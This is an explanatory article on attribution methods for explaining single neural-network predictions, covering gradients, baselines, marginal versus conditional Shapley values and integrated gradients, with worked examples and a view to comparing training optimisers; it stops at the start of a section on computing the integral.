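# Attribution methods: explaining single predictions of neural networks and comparing training optimisers by their explanations

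## What an attribution is

An attribution method scores each part of a trained neural network's input by how much it mattered to one prediction. In a photograph, the parts are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the picture. In a patient's record, the parts are entries such as age, type of chest pain or the result of a stress test. Engineers and scientists use the scores to find out what a network relies on. A few studies have also adapted measures of this kind to compare networks trained with different optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training.

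### Networks and gradients

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, called features, and computes output numbers from them. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic building block, a dense layer, which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds a constant called the bias and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. Even a modest network with ten features, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 11,301 weights and biases.

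The non-linear step makes explanation hard because it makes the effect of one feature depend on the values of the others. A feature can therefore matter a great deal for one input and not at all for the next. Without this step, the layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and anyone could read a feature's part in the result from its weight.

A network that classifies inputs ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Below, f(x) is a single number, usually the logit of one class.

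A gradient lists, for each variable, the rate at which the output changes when that variable changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the function x1·x2 at the point (3, 5), the gradient is (5, 3), because a small change in x1 changes the output by five times as much and a small change in x2 by three times as much. A network has two sets of variables, its weights and its inputs, and their gradients are easy to confuse. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while many attribution methods hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes both by working backwards through the layers.

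### Training and optimisers

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers in the training data. The optimiser turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights, over and over. Four optimisers come up repeatedly in the comparisons below:

- SGD, stochastic gradient descent, moves the weights a small step against the gradient, which it estimates from a random handful of training examples.
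- Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to give each weight its own step size.
- AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), is Adam with weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at every step) applied separately from the gradient step.
- Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Muon* (2024), averages the gradients of a whole weight matrix over time and evens out the result, so that the step is about equally large in every direction.

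Muon evens out the size of the weight update across directions. Any gradient matrix G factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the singular values, which measure the gradient's strength along each direction. In the simplified form that *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) gives, SGD subtracts ηUΣVᵀ from the weights, where η is the learning rate, and Muon subtracts roughly ηUVᵀ, so weak directions get as large a step as strong ones. Muon only approximates UVᵀ, using an iteration that, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), fails to even out directions whose singular values are small enough.

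Muon also works only on matrices. AdamW still trains the biases, the embeddings and the output layer (*BMuon*, 2026). A classifier "trained with Muon" is therefore trained by two optimisers, and AdamW trains the layer that produces its logits.

Optimisers differ in more than speed. Loshchilov and Hutter found that their change to Adam substantially improved its performance on new data, enough for it to compete with SGD on image classification, where SGD had usually done better. If the optimiser can change how well a network classifies unfamiliar images, it may also change which features the network relies on, which accuracy does not measure. A comparison of optimisers must also account for chance. A training run is a single training of a network with a given optimiser, settings and random seed, and two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights.

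### The attribution vector

Let f be a network and x = (x1, …, xd) an input with d features. An attribution is a list of d numbers, φ(f, x) = (φ1, …, φd), in which φi expresses how much feature i mattered to the output f(x). The scores depend on both the network and the input, so two networks may give different scores for the same input even when they predict the same class. A comparison of optimisers keeps x fixed and changes f, since each optimiser trains a different network.

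A positive score usually means that the feature raised the output and a negative score that it lowered it, though some methods keep only the size of the score. Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input to compare the prediction against. Many of these methods satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output at x minus the output at the baseline.

This fixes the form of the answer but does not define "how much it mattered". Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method defines importance through its own assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They consider a heat map an incomplete result unless those assumptions are stated. That seems right, and it is why the methods need separate treatment.

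*Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature attribution alongside data attribution and component attribution. Data attribution scores each training example by how much it shaped the output. The simplest way to do this is to retrain the network without that example. Component attribution scores internal parts of the network, such as neurons or layers. Concept explanations, a separate line of work, use properties that a person would recognise, such as "has an engine", which no single pixel can represent.

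Researchers were scoring features for single predictions before the boom in deep learning. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, took the gradient of the predicted probability at a single data point and called it an explanation vector. They wanted to help chemists decide how to modify promising compounds in drug discovery, and their vectors matched what chemists already knew about toxic groups of atoms. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did much the same for image classifiers, using the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which takes a single backward pass. Their network was trained only on image labels, not the positions of objects, yet the maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition, where the winner's error rate was 29.9%. Deng, Pei and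 colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, list debugging models, studying how a molecule's structure affects its activity, and searching for mathematical conjectures among present uses.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

Baehrens and colleagues contrasted their method with what they called the ensemble view, which gives each feature one importance for the whole dataset. Their first example is a set of points on a plane, where one class fills a right-angled triangle and the other lies around it. The two coordinates are equally important over the whole dataset, as a standard feature-selection method correctly shows. But near either of the two shorter sides, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both coordinates matter only along the hypotenuse and at the corners.

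Their second example uses real data on 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements. The task was to tell the species *versicolor* from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*, which formed a single class. The classifier assigned each flower the majority label among its nearest neighbours. This rule has no useful gradient, so the researchers fitted a smooth approximation to it and took the gradient of that. Petal size mattered most, but in opposite directions, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. Averaging the signed scores over the combined class would cancel the two effects at least partly, making petal size look less important than it is for either species. Averaging the absolute values of the scores avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effects.

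Wright and colleagues make the same distinction between local explanations, which concern one patient's prediction, and global ones, which concern the model as a whole. A doctor treating one patient needs a local explanation and has little use for an average. Comparing two optimisers requires a summary over many inputs, because a difference on a single input may be an accident of that input. The summary describes the network on a particular dataset and can change when the dataset does. The concept measures that later sections apply to optimisers are also summaries, averaged over chosen groups of inputs.

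### The model and the world

An attribution score describes how a network uses a feature, though people are tempted to read a high score as a discovery about the subject matter. Wright and colleagues use a dataset of 270 patients to predict heart disease from 13 features, including the result of a thallium stress test. Of the patients with a normal result, 22% had heart disease, compared with 74% of the rest. A network trained on these records should therefore use the test result, and a good attribution method would give it a high score for many patients. The score would correctly reflect the network's use of the test, but the test result does not cause heart disease. Changing it in a patient's record would change the prediction without affecting the patient's heart.

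Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers make this mistake, for instance when they rank features by their importance "for the underlying phenomenon". Such a claim needs a causal model of the phenomenon, with its own assumptions and evidence, and no standard attribution method supplies one.

Causal language about the network itself is easier to defend, because anyone can change one input number, run the network again and see what happens to the output. Deng and colleagues point out that one of the simplest methods, which masks a single feature and records the change, can be read as measuring a causal effect in this sense. Sarpong and Commey are stricter and say that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a claim about an effect on a program's output is much weaker than a claim about an effect on a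 patient.

Even though a score describes the network, it doesn't predict how the network's output would change if the feature changed. For example, a function of one feature might rise from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. At an input of 1 with a baseline of 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be 1, but raising the feature by another unit leaves the output unchanged.

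An attribution can also be used to find differences between what a model relies on and what matters in the world. Suppose a network that detects COVID-19 in chest images relies on a marking that one hospital prints in the corner. A faithful heat map highlights that corner, which has no medical value but shows the developers that the network is using a shortcut. Deng and colleagues list reducing such shortcuts in COVID-19 detection among the current uses of attribution.

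### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks have too many weights for anyone to verify an attribution by eye, so it helps to have one that fits on a line:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 1)

It has two features, weights of 2 and 1, a bias of −1 and a single ReLU. It is the smallest case of the shallow network that Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes as a sum of such units. The prediction to explain is the one at x = (1, 1), where the output is 2. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0. Setting each feature either to its actual value or to its baseline value gives four cases:

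| x1 | x2 | 2·x1 + x2 − 1 | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The output rises by 2 between the baseline and the input, and completeness requires the two scores to add up to that 2. It is not obvious how to divide the 2 between x1 and x2, even though the network is fully known. At (1, 1) the weighted features are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, but the bias subtracts 1, and this has to be taken out of one or both scores. In addition, x2 has no effect on its own but adds 1 once x1 is present.

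## Choosing the output, the features and the baseline

Before dividing the small network's output between x1 and x2, someone has to choose which number to explain, which parts of the input get a score, and what the network should compute when a part is absent. Each choice can change the scores even if the network stays the same. Software packages have defaults for all three, so users may never notice these choices.

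### Logits, probabilities and differences

Much attribution work on classifiers explains the logit of one class. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) concluded that a single logit is meaningless on its own, because g(x) can be chosen to change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier's behaviour.

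Suppose the small network's output is the logit of class A, and the logit of class B is always 0. At (1, 1) the logits are 2 and 0, the probability of A is about 0.88, and the gradient of A's logit is (2, 1). Subtracting 2·x1 from both logits gives a second classifier with the same probabilities for every input. At (1, 1) its logits are 0 and −2, and the gradient of A's logit is (0, 1), so x1 has no local effect on that logit. The gradient of the difference between the two logits, A's minus B's, is (2, 1) in both classifiers.

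This matters for comparing optimisers because two trainings could produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logit gradients, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out. A comparison based on one logit could then show a difference that affects no prediction. It is less clear how much ordinary training runs differ in this way. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the logit gradients of standard networks are far more orderly than they need to be, and conjecture that training happens to align the logits with the distribution of the images.

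Explaining the probability removes the problem, since the shared term cancels. Write z_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its probability. *ECSEL* (2026) derives how p_c responds to a proportional change in a feature, and the formula has the same form for an ordinary change:

∂p_c/∂x_j = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x_j − Σ_r p_r · ∂z_r/∂x_j)

A feature raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average increase across all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Explaining a class's probability therefore means comparing that class with all the others, with the most weight on the most probable ones.

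A drawback of probabilities is that they flatten out near 0 and 1. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.1 when the logits are 2 and 0, and about 0.00005 when they are 10 and 0, so the gradient almost vanishes for a confident prediction. Effects that add up in the logits also don't add up in the probabilities. Raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 2 to 4 raises the probability only to 0.98. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits for this reason.

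The difference between two logits avoids both problems. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the logit of a target class minus that of a "foil", the alternative class it is compared with. The user has to choose the foil, and the explanation depends on that choice. The features that separate a husky from a wolf are unlikely to be those that separate a husky from a teapot. The logit difference still looks like the safest choice for comparing two networks, as long as both use the same pair of classes.

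The best output may also vary with the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests methods on networks with planted triggers, so the researchers know which pixels matter. They settled on probabilities for class activation maps, which build a heat map from a network's internal layers, and logits for gradient-based methods. The gap between the two outputs narrowed as the number of classes grew.

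### Pixels or regions, words or tokens

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and a single pixel rarely matters because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Methods that mask parts of an image therefore often score superpixels, which are patches of similar adjoining pixels. For text, the features can be whole words or tokens, which are the fragments that a language model's software splits words into.

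Finer features can give more detail but take more computation to score. A masking method relies only on running the network on masked inputs, and d features can be present or absent in 2^d combinations. A sentence split into ten words has 1,024 combinations, while the same sentence split into twenty tokens has more than a million. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that, with a fixed number of runs, splitting the input too finely can make faithful scores impossible to recover. Coarse features hide how much each part contributed. For example, if x1 and x2 in the small network count as one feature, that feature gets the whole score of 2.

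Explanations of predictions from tabular data also depend on how the columns are coded. Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that routine preprocessing can significantly alter explanations from SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. They also built an attack that hides the importance of a protected feature with minimal impact on the predictions.

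*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) freezes a random forest trained to predict income and sorts only the age column into bins. Two other things can be mistaken for an effect of the binning on the explanations. Explanation methods that use random sampling give slightly different scores on every run, so a change smaller than this variation is not evidence of an effect. And if the forest receives a representative age for each bin instead of the person's real age, the input itself has changed as well as how it is described.

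### What "absent" means

A network needs a number in every input slot, so nobody can simply leave a feature out. A value function v(S) fixes what to compute when only the features in the set S are present. Write x_S for their values and S̄ for the absent features. Three definitions dominate:

- **Single reference:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_S̄). Absent features take their values from one baseline input x′.
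- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]. Absent features take their values from random examples in the data, whatever the present features are, and v(S) is the average output.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Absent features take only values that occur together with the present ones.

Suppose a patient's weight is present and height is absent. A single reference might replace the missing height with the average height. Marginal absence replaces it with heights drawn from all patients, and conditional absence replaces it with heights drawn from patients of the same weight.

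The three can differ even on the small network. Let half of the data be (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1), and explain the output at (1, 1):

| Present features | Single reference (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When only x1 is present, marginal absence sets x2 to 0 or 1 with equal chance and averages the outputs 1 and 2. Conditional absence keeps x2 at 1, because x1 = 1 occurs only with x2 = 1. So x2 on its own adds nothing under the first two definitions and adds 1 under the third.

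*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also covers a variant that draws each absent feature separately, so the absent features may not even be consistent with one another. On this data, it would give an average output of 0.75 instead of 1, because it includes the cases (1, 0) and (0, 1). The analysts in that study rated this variant the clearest, although it makes unrealistic inputs more common.

Using a single reference as the baseline takes little compute, because the network runs only once for each set S, but the result depends heavily on the baseline chosen. If the small network's baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the baseline output is 1, so only 1 remains to divide. All of it goes to x2, because x1 has the same value in the baseline and the input. With (0, 1), the baseline output is 0 and x1 gets the full 2. These results are consistent, because each compares the prediction with the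 output at a different baseline.

Marginal absence needs a sample of the data and one run per example for each S. It averages the single-reference result over many baselines.

Conditional absence is much harder to compute, because it requires the distribution of the absent features given every possible set of present ones. Looking up matching examples soon fails, since a dataset may contain nobody else who is exactly 5.879 feet tall, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that if every value in the input is unique in the data, any one feature identifies the whole row, so all features get equal credit whatever the model computes.

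Researchers therefore fit a second model to estimate the missing distributions or the expected output directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables for this. Errors in the second model carry over into the attribution. They are hard to measure because the true conditional distribution is unknown outside simple synthetic cases.

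If the features are independent, marginal and conditional absence are the same. If f is also linear, a single reference at the mean of the data gives the same credits. Even when the features are dependent, marginal and conditional credits both add up to f(x) minus the average output, and differ only in how that total is divided among the features.

### A feature that copies another

The disagreement is easiest to see when one feature duplicates another. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, and suppose x2 always equals x1, as when a table records the same measurement twice. Both features have mean 0 and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1 above its mean, and this difference is divided between the features. The Shapley value gives each feature its average effect over the two orders in which they can be added.

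Under marginal absence, x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it is added first or second. The network's output doesn't depend on x2, so adding x2 changes nothing in either order, and the credits are (1, 0).

Under conditional absence, learning that x2 = 1 reveals that x1 = 1. Adding x2 first raises the expected output by 1, and adding it second raises the output by 0, for an average of ½. The same holds for x1, so the credits are (½, ½), and x2 gets half the credit even though the network never uses it.

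### The dispute over correlated features

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a version of this example to argue for marginal absence. Lundberg and Lee had introduced SHAP in 2017 with a conditional definition and a marginal approximation to it. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

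Their causal argument concerns only the program. Changing the number entered for a patient's weight doesn't change the other inputs, however strongly weight is linked to those properties in real patients. The marginal formula gives exactly the expected output after such a change.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional absence on similar grounds. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional absence still gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a feature it ignores.

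They prefer a single reference, and also criticise comparison with an average. For f = x1 + x2 at the input (2, 2), the two features can get different credit if their averages differ, even though f depends on both in the same way. Janzing and colleagues reply that the credit should differ, because the value further from its average does more to make the output unusual. This seems right if the question is why an output differs from the average, since a feature at its average contributes nothing to that difference.

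Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue instead for conditional absence. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal credit for sex was zero. Conditional absence gave similar explanations for both networks.

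The trick works because many different functions give the same outputs on all the real data. In the duplicate example, 11·x1 − 10·x2 equals x1 whenever x1 = x2. Its marginal credits at (1, 1) are 11 and −10, while its conditional credits are still ½ each. Zero credit for sex may accurately describe how the network uses that column and still mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions have the same bias as before.

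Frye and colleagues' other main experiment is harder to dismiss because nobody tampered with the model. They generated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value of 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Explanations using marginal absence failed to do this in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while those using conditional absence had a far lower error rate. Marginal absence fills in absent features from another example, which mixed zeros with ones and so created new outliers.

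Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional absence a catch-22. Marginal absence requires running the model on inputs that cannot occur. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, drawing it at random will almost always give a value that isn't their product. Conditional absence avoids this, but the credit it gives each feature depends on which redundant features are in the dataset.

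Suppose f = xA·xB, where the two features are independent with mean 0 and both equal 1 in the input. Each feature gets a credit of ½. If a column C that copies B is added, then under conditional absence A's credit rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. The predictions are unchanged, but A now looks twice as important as B and C together.

In reply, Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each definition suits a different purpose. Their first test used a linear model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by credit, replaced them one at a time with average values and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal credit is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the change that the replacement produces.

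In their second, more informative test, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response caused by 40 of them, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The researchers could also spread credit across correlated genes by training with a different penalty, which spread the model's own weights.

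The dispute is still open. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for tree-based models, use marginal absence by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version "has become standard".

Chen, Janizek and colleagues make the stronger argument, and their distinction matters for comparing optimisers. Suppose training with one optimiser gives f = x1 and training with another gives f = (x1 + x2)/2, on data where x2 copies x1. Marginal credits are (1, 0) for the first network and (½, ½) for the second, while conditional credits are (½, ½) for both. Conditional absence cannot distinguish networks that give the same outputs on all the data, so a study of how optimisers spread weight over similar features needs marginal absence or a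 single reference.

### Inputs that never occur

That sensitivity has a drawback, because both definitions run the network on unrealistic inputs. In an example from Frye and colleagues, keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and taking the rest from other digits produces scattered fragments that don't look like any digit. Training does little to determine a network's output on such images, so v(S) is well defined but may have little connection with how the network handles real digits. Two networks could agree on every real image and still get different attributions only because they differ on the fragments.

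*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a way to detect part of the problem. Masking random features should not push a network's predictions towards particular classes. If the overall distribution of predictions does shift, the shift measures what the paper calls missingness bias. Anyone comparing two networks could run this check on both before comparing their attributions.

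### Baselines in practice

For images, the usual single baselines are a black image, the average image and a blurred copy of the input. Pixels that match the baseline get no credit, so a black baseline cannot show that a dark region mattered. In tabular data, a baseline of zero can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model in which being male gets a credit of 0 if the table codes male as 0, and −10 if it codes male as 1. Using the mean as the baseline removes this dependence on coding, but the mean of a gender column doesn't match any person in the data.

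A baseline chosen for the task often makes more sense. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other fixed traits, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains tumour detection in microscope slides by comparing them with patches from tumour-free slides. Weather and climate problems may have several reasonable baselines. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast and another run from the same set of forecasts.

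In text, even a plausible replacement word can distort the result. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examines the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier labels negative. Replacing "confusing" with "brief" lowers the probability of a negative label to 0.03, and also replacing "plot" with "practice" raises it to 0.51. "Plot" then seems to count strongly against the negative label, but only because "practice" makes that label more likely. Lu proposes replacements that carry no information about the label, and approximates them by reweighting samples according to the classifier's uncertainty.

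When no single baseline is clearly best, researchers can average over many. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several ways to do this for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The best-known one, expected gradients, draws its baselines from the data, so it depends less on any one of them.

The choice of baseline can have a large effect on attribution quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs using DiffID, a measure of attribution quality (higher is better). The score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which follows a different path from baseline to input, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345.

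Such scores are an unreliable basis for choosing a baseline, because many of the tests that produce them need a baseline too. One common test replaces the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls, so someone must choose the replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that this choice can change which method scores best, even for a linear model. Integrated gradients and several other methods are optimal when the test replaces pixels with zeros, but different methods score best when it uses random noise.

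## Gradients and integrated gradients

The attribution methods that need the least computation use only the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. A forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass then gives the derivatives for every feature. A photograph with 50,176 pixels therefore needs no more passes than a table row with ten columns.

### The plain gradient

The plain gradient, or saliency map, scores each feature by its partial derivative at the input:

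φi = ∂f(x)/∂xi

This measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. At (1, 1) the small network's ReLU is active, so the scores are (2, 1). The formula has no baseline, and the scores need not add up to any particular value.

Drawing the scores as a picture requires further choices. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. Dropping the sign makes sense for photographs because, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*, the gradient for a ball would be negative if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one. They also found that a few pixels have far higher gradients than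 the rest, and that without a cap on these values a map can come out almost entirely black.

The gradient fails as an attribution where the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature accounts for the whole output.

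Gradient maps of photographs also look noisy, with high scores on scattered pixels that have no obvious connection to the object. Smilkov and colleagues found that one likely reason is that the gradient can differ greatly between nearly identical images. They gradually added a little noise to a photograph, ending with a copy that looked identical to the original, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives changed sharply, even though the network classified every image in between correctly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps wherever the input crosses from one to the next.

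Another possibility is that the scattered pixels do matter to the network. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They covered the upper left corner of every training image with a patch of random values and trained a network on these images. The patch had nothing to do with the class, yet the gradient there was not zero, and they concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful.

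That conclusion goes a little far. A nonzero derivative means that a slight change to the patch would slightly change the logit, and in this network it would. The experiment does show that a network can respond to useless pixels. In a second test, the researchers blanked out parts of the network's internal layers, and the correct class lost more of its lead when they blanked out the object than the background. The gradient accurately describes the effect of tiny changes, but it is a poor guide to what decides the class.

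### Gradient times input

In a linear model, feature i contributes its weight times its value. Gradient times input carries this over to networks by using the derivative as the weight:

φi = xi · ∂f(x)/∂xi

The method takes the same amount of computation as the plain gradient. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that the method is a first-order Taylor approximation with a baseline of zero, so it treats the network as if its gradient stayed constant between x and zero.

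On the small network, gradient times input again gives the scores (2, 1). They add up to 3, but the output rises by only 2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The slopes at (1, 1) are those of 2·x1 + x2 − 1, which rises by 3, from −1 at the origin to 2 at (1, 1). The ReLU sets the output at the origin to 0, so the scores include a rise from −1 to 0 that the output doesn't make.

Biases can make the sum of gradient times input differ from a ReLU network's output. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output and the gradient stays the same along the line from zero to x, so gradient times input adds up to the output exactly. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved conditions under which gradient-based methods coincide or approximate one another.

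Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation, because a zero gradient still gives a zero score. It also brings in the drawbacks of a zero baseline. The scores depend on how a feature is coded and, as Smilkov and colleagues note, a black ball always scores zero in images that code black as 0. The multiplication makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph rather than from the network.

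### SmoothGrad

If the gradient jumps about at small scales, an average over nearby inputs should be more stable. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

φi = (1/n) · Σk ∂f(x + εk)/∂xi, with each εk drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

This measures the typical sensitivity in a neighbourhood of x and takes n forward and n backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. A cleaner map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers had no correct maps to compare theirs with, so they judged them by eye on a random sample of 200 images.

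In the small network, SmoothGrad's scores depend on σ. With σ = 0.2, the noise almost never switches the ReLU off, so the scores stay at (2, 1). With σ = 1, it does so in about 19% of samples, and the average scores fall to roughly (1.63, 0.81). Neither pair adds up to 2. SmoothGrad also helps with saturation only if the noise reaches beyond the flat region. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2 with σ = 0.2, a sample would have to fall five standard deviations below x to reach the region where the gradient is nonzero.

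Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the images during training made the maps cleaner, even without averaging afterwards. Training can therefore change how noisy a network's gradient maps look. This matters for comparing optimisers because two networks could rely on the same parts of an image and still produce maps with different amounts of noise.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

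φi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xi dα

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. Their product is the share of the output's change that comes from feature i when all the features move together at a steady rate. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. The distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in the output.

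For the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The ReLU's input is 3α − 1, so it becomes active at α = 1/3. The gradient is (0, 0) for the first third of the line and (2, 1) for the remaining two thirds. The scores are therefore (4/3, 2/3), which add up to 2.

The method was designed to meet two requirements, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity means that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. A companion requirement, often called dummy, gives a score of zero to any feature that the function doesn't depend on. Implementation invariance means that two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however different their weights or layers. The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance but fails sensitivity,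 as the saturated example shows. DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the layers, satisfies sensitivity but fails implementation invariance.

Implementation invariance is especially useful when comparing training runs. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, and training may end at any of them. A method without this property could give different attributions for two networks that behave identically.

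Integrated gradients is invariant because it uses nothing but the function's own derivatives. It also satisfies completeness, and sensitivity follows from that, since a single changed feature must receive the whole change in output. Completeness itself follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write γ(α) = x′ + α·(x − x′) for the point reached at α. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

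d f(γ(α))/dα = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂f(γ(α))/∂xi

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 turns the left side into the output at the end of the line minus the output at the start, f(x) − f(x′). On the right side, each distance xi − x′i is constant and moves outside its integral, leaving the sum of the scores φi. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) derives the method this way and uses it to explain how a network recognises physical exertion from heart recordings. With a resting heartbeat as the baseline, the P and T waves had the highest scores.

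The proof holds if the line crosses the kink of a ReLU, but not if it runs along it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the derivatives don't exist at any point. Software usually sets the derivative of a ReLU at 0 to 0. Code that computes the maximum as max(0, x1 − x2) + x2 then gives the scores (0, 1), while code that uses max(0, x2 − x1) + x1 gives (1, 0). Implementation invariance, which holds in theory, therefore fails in practice on such a line.

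### Computing the integral

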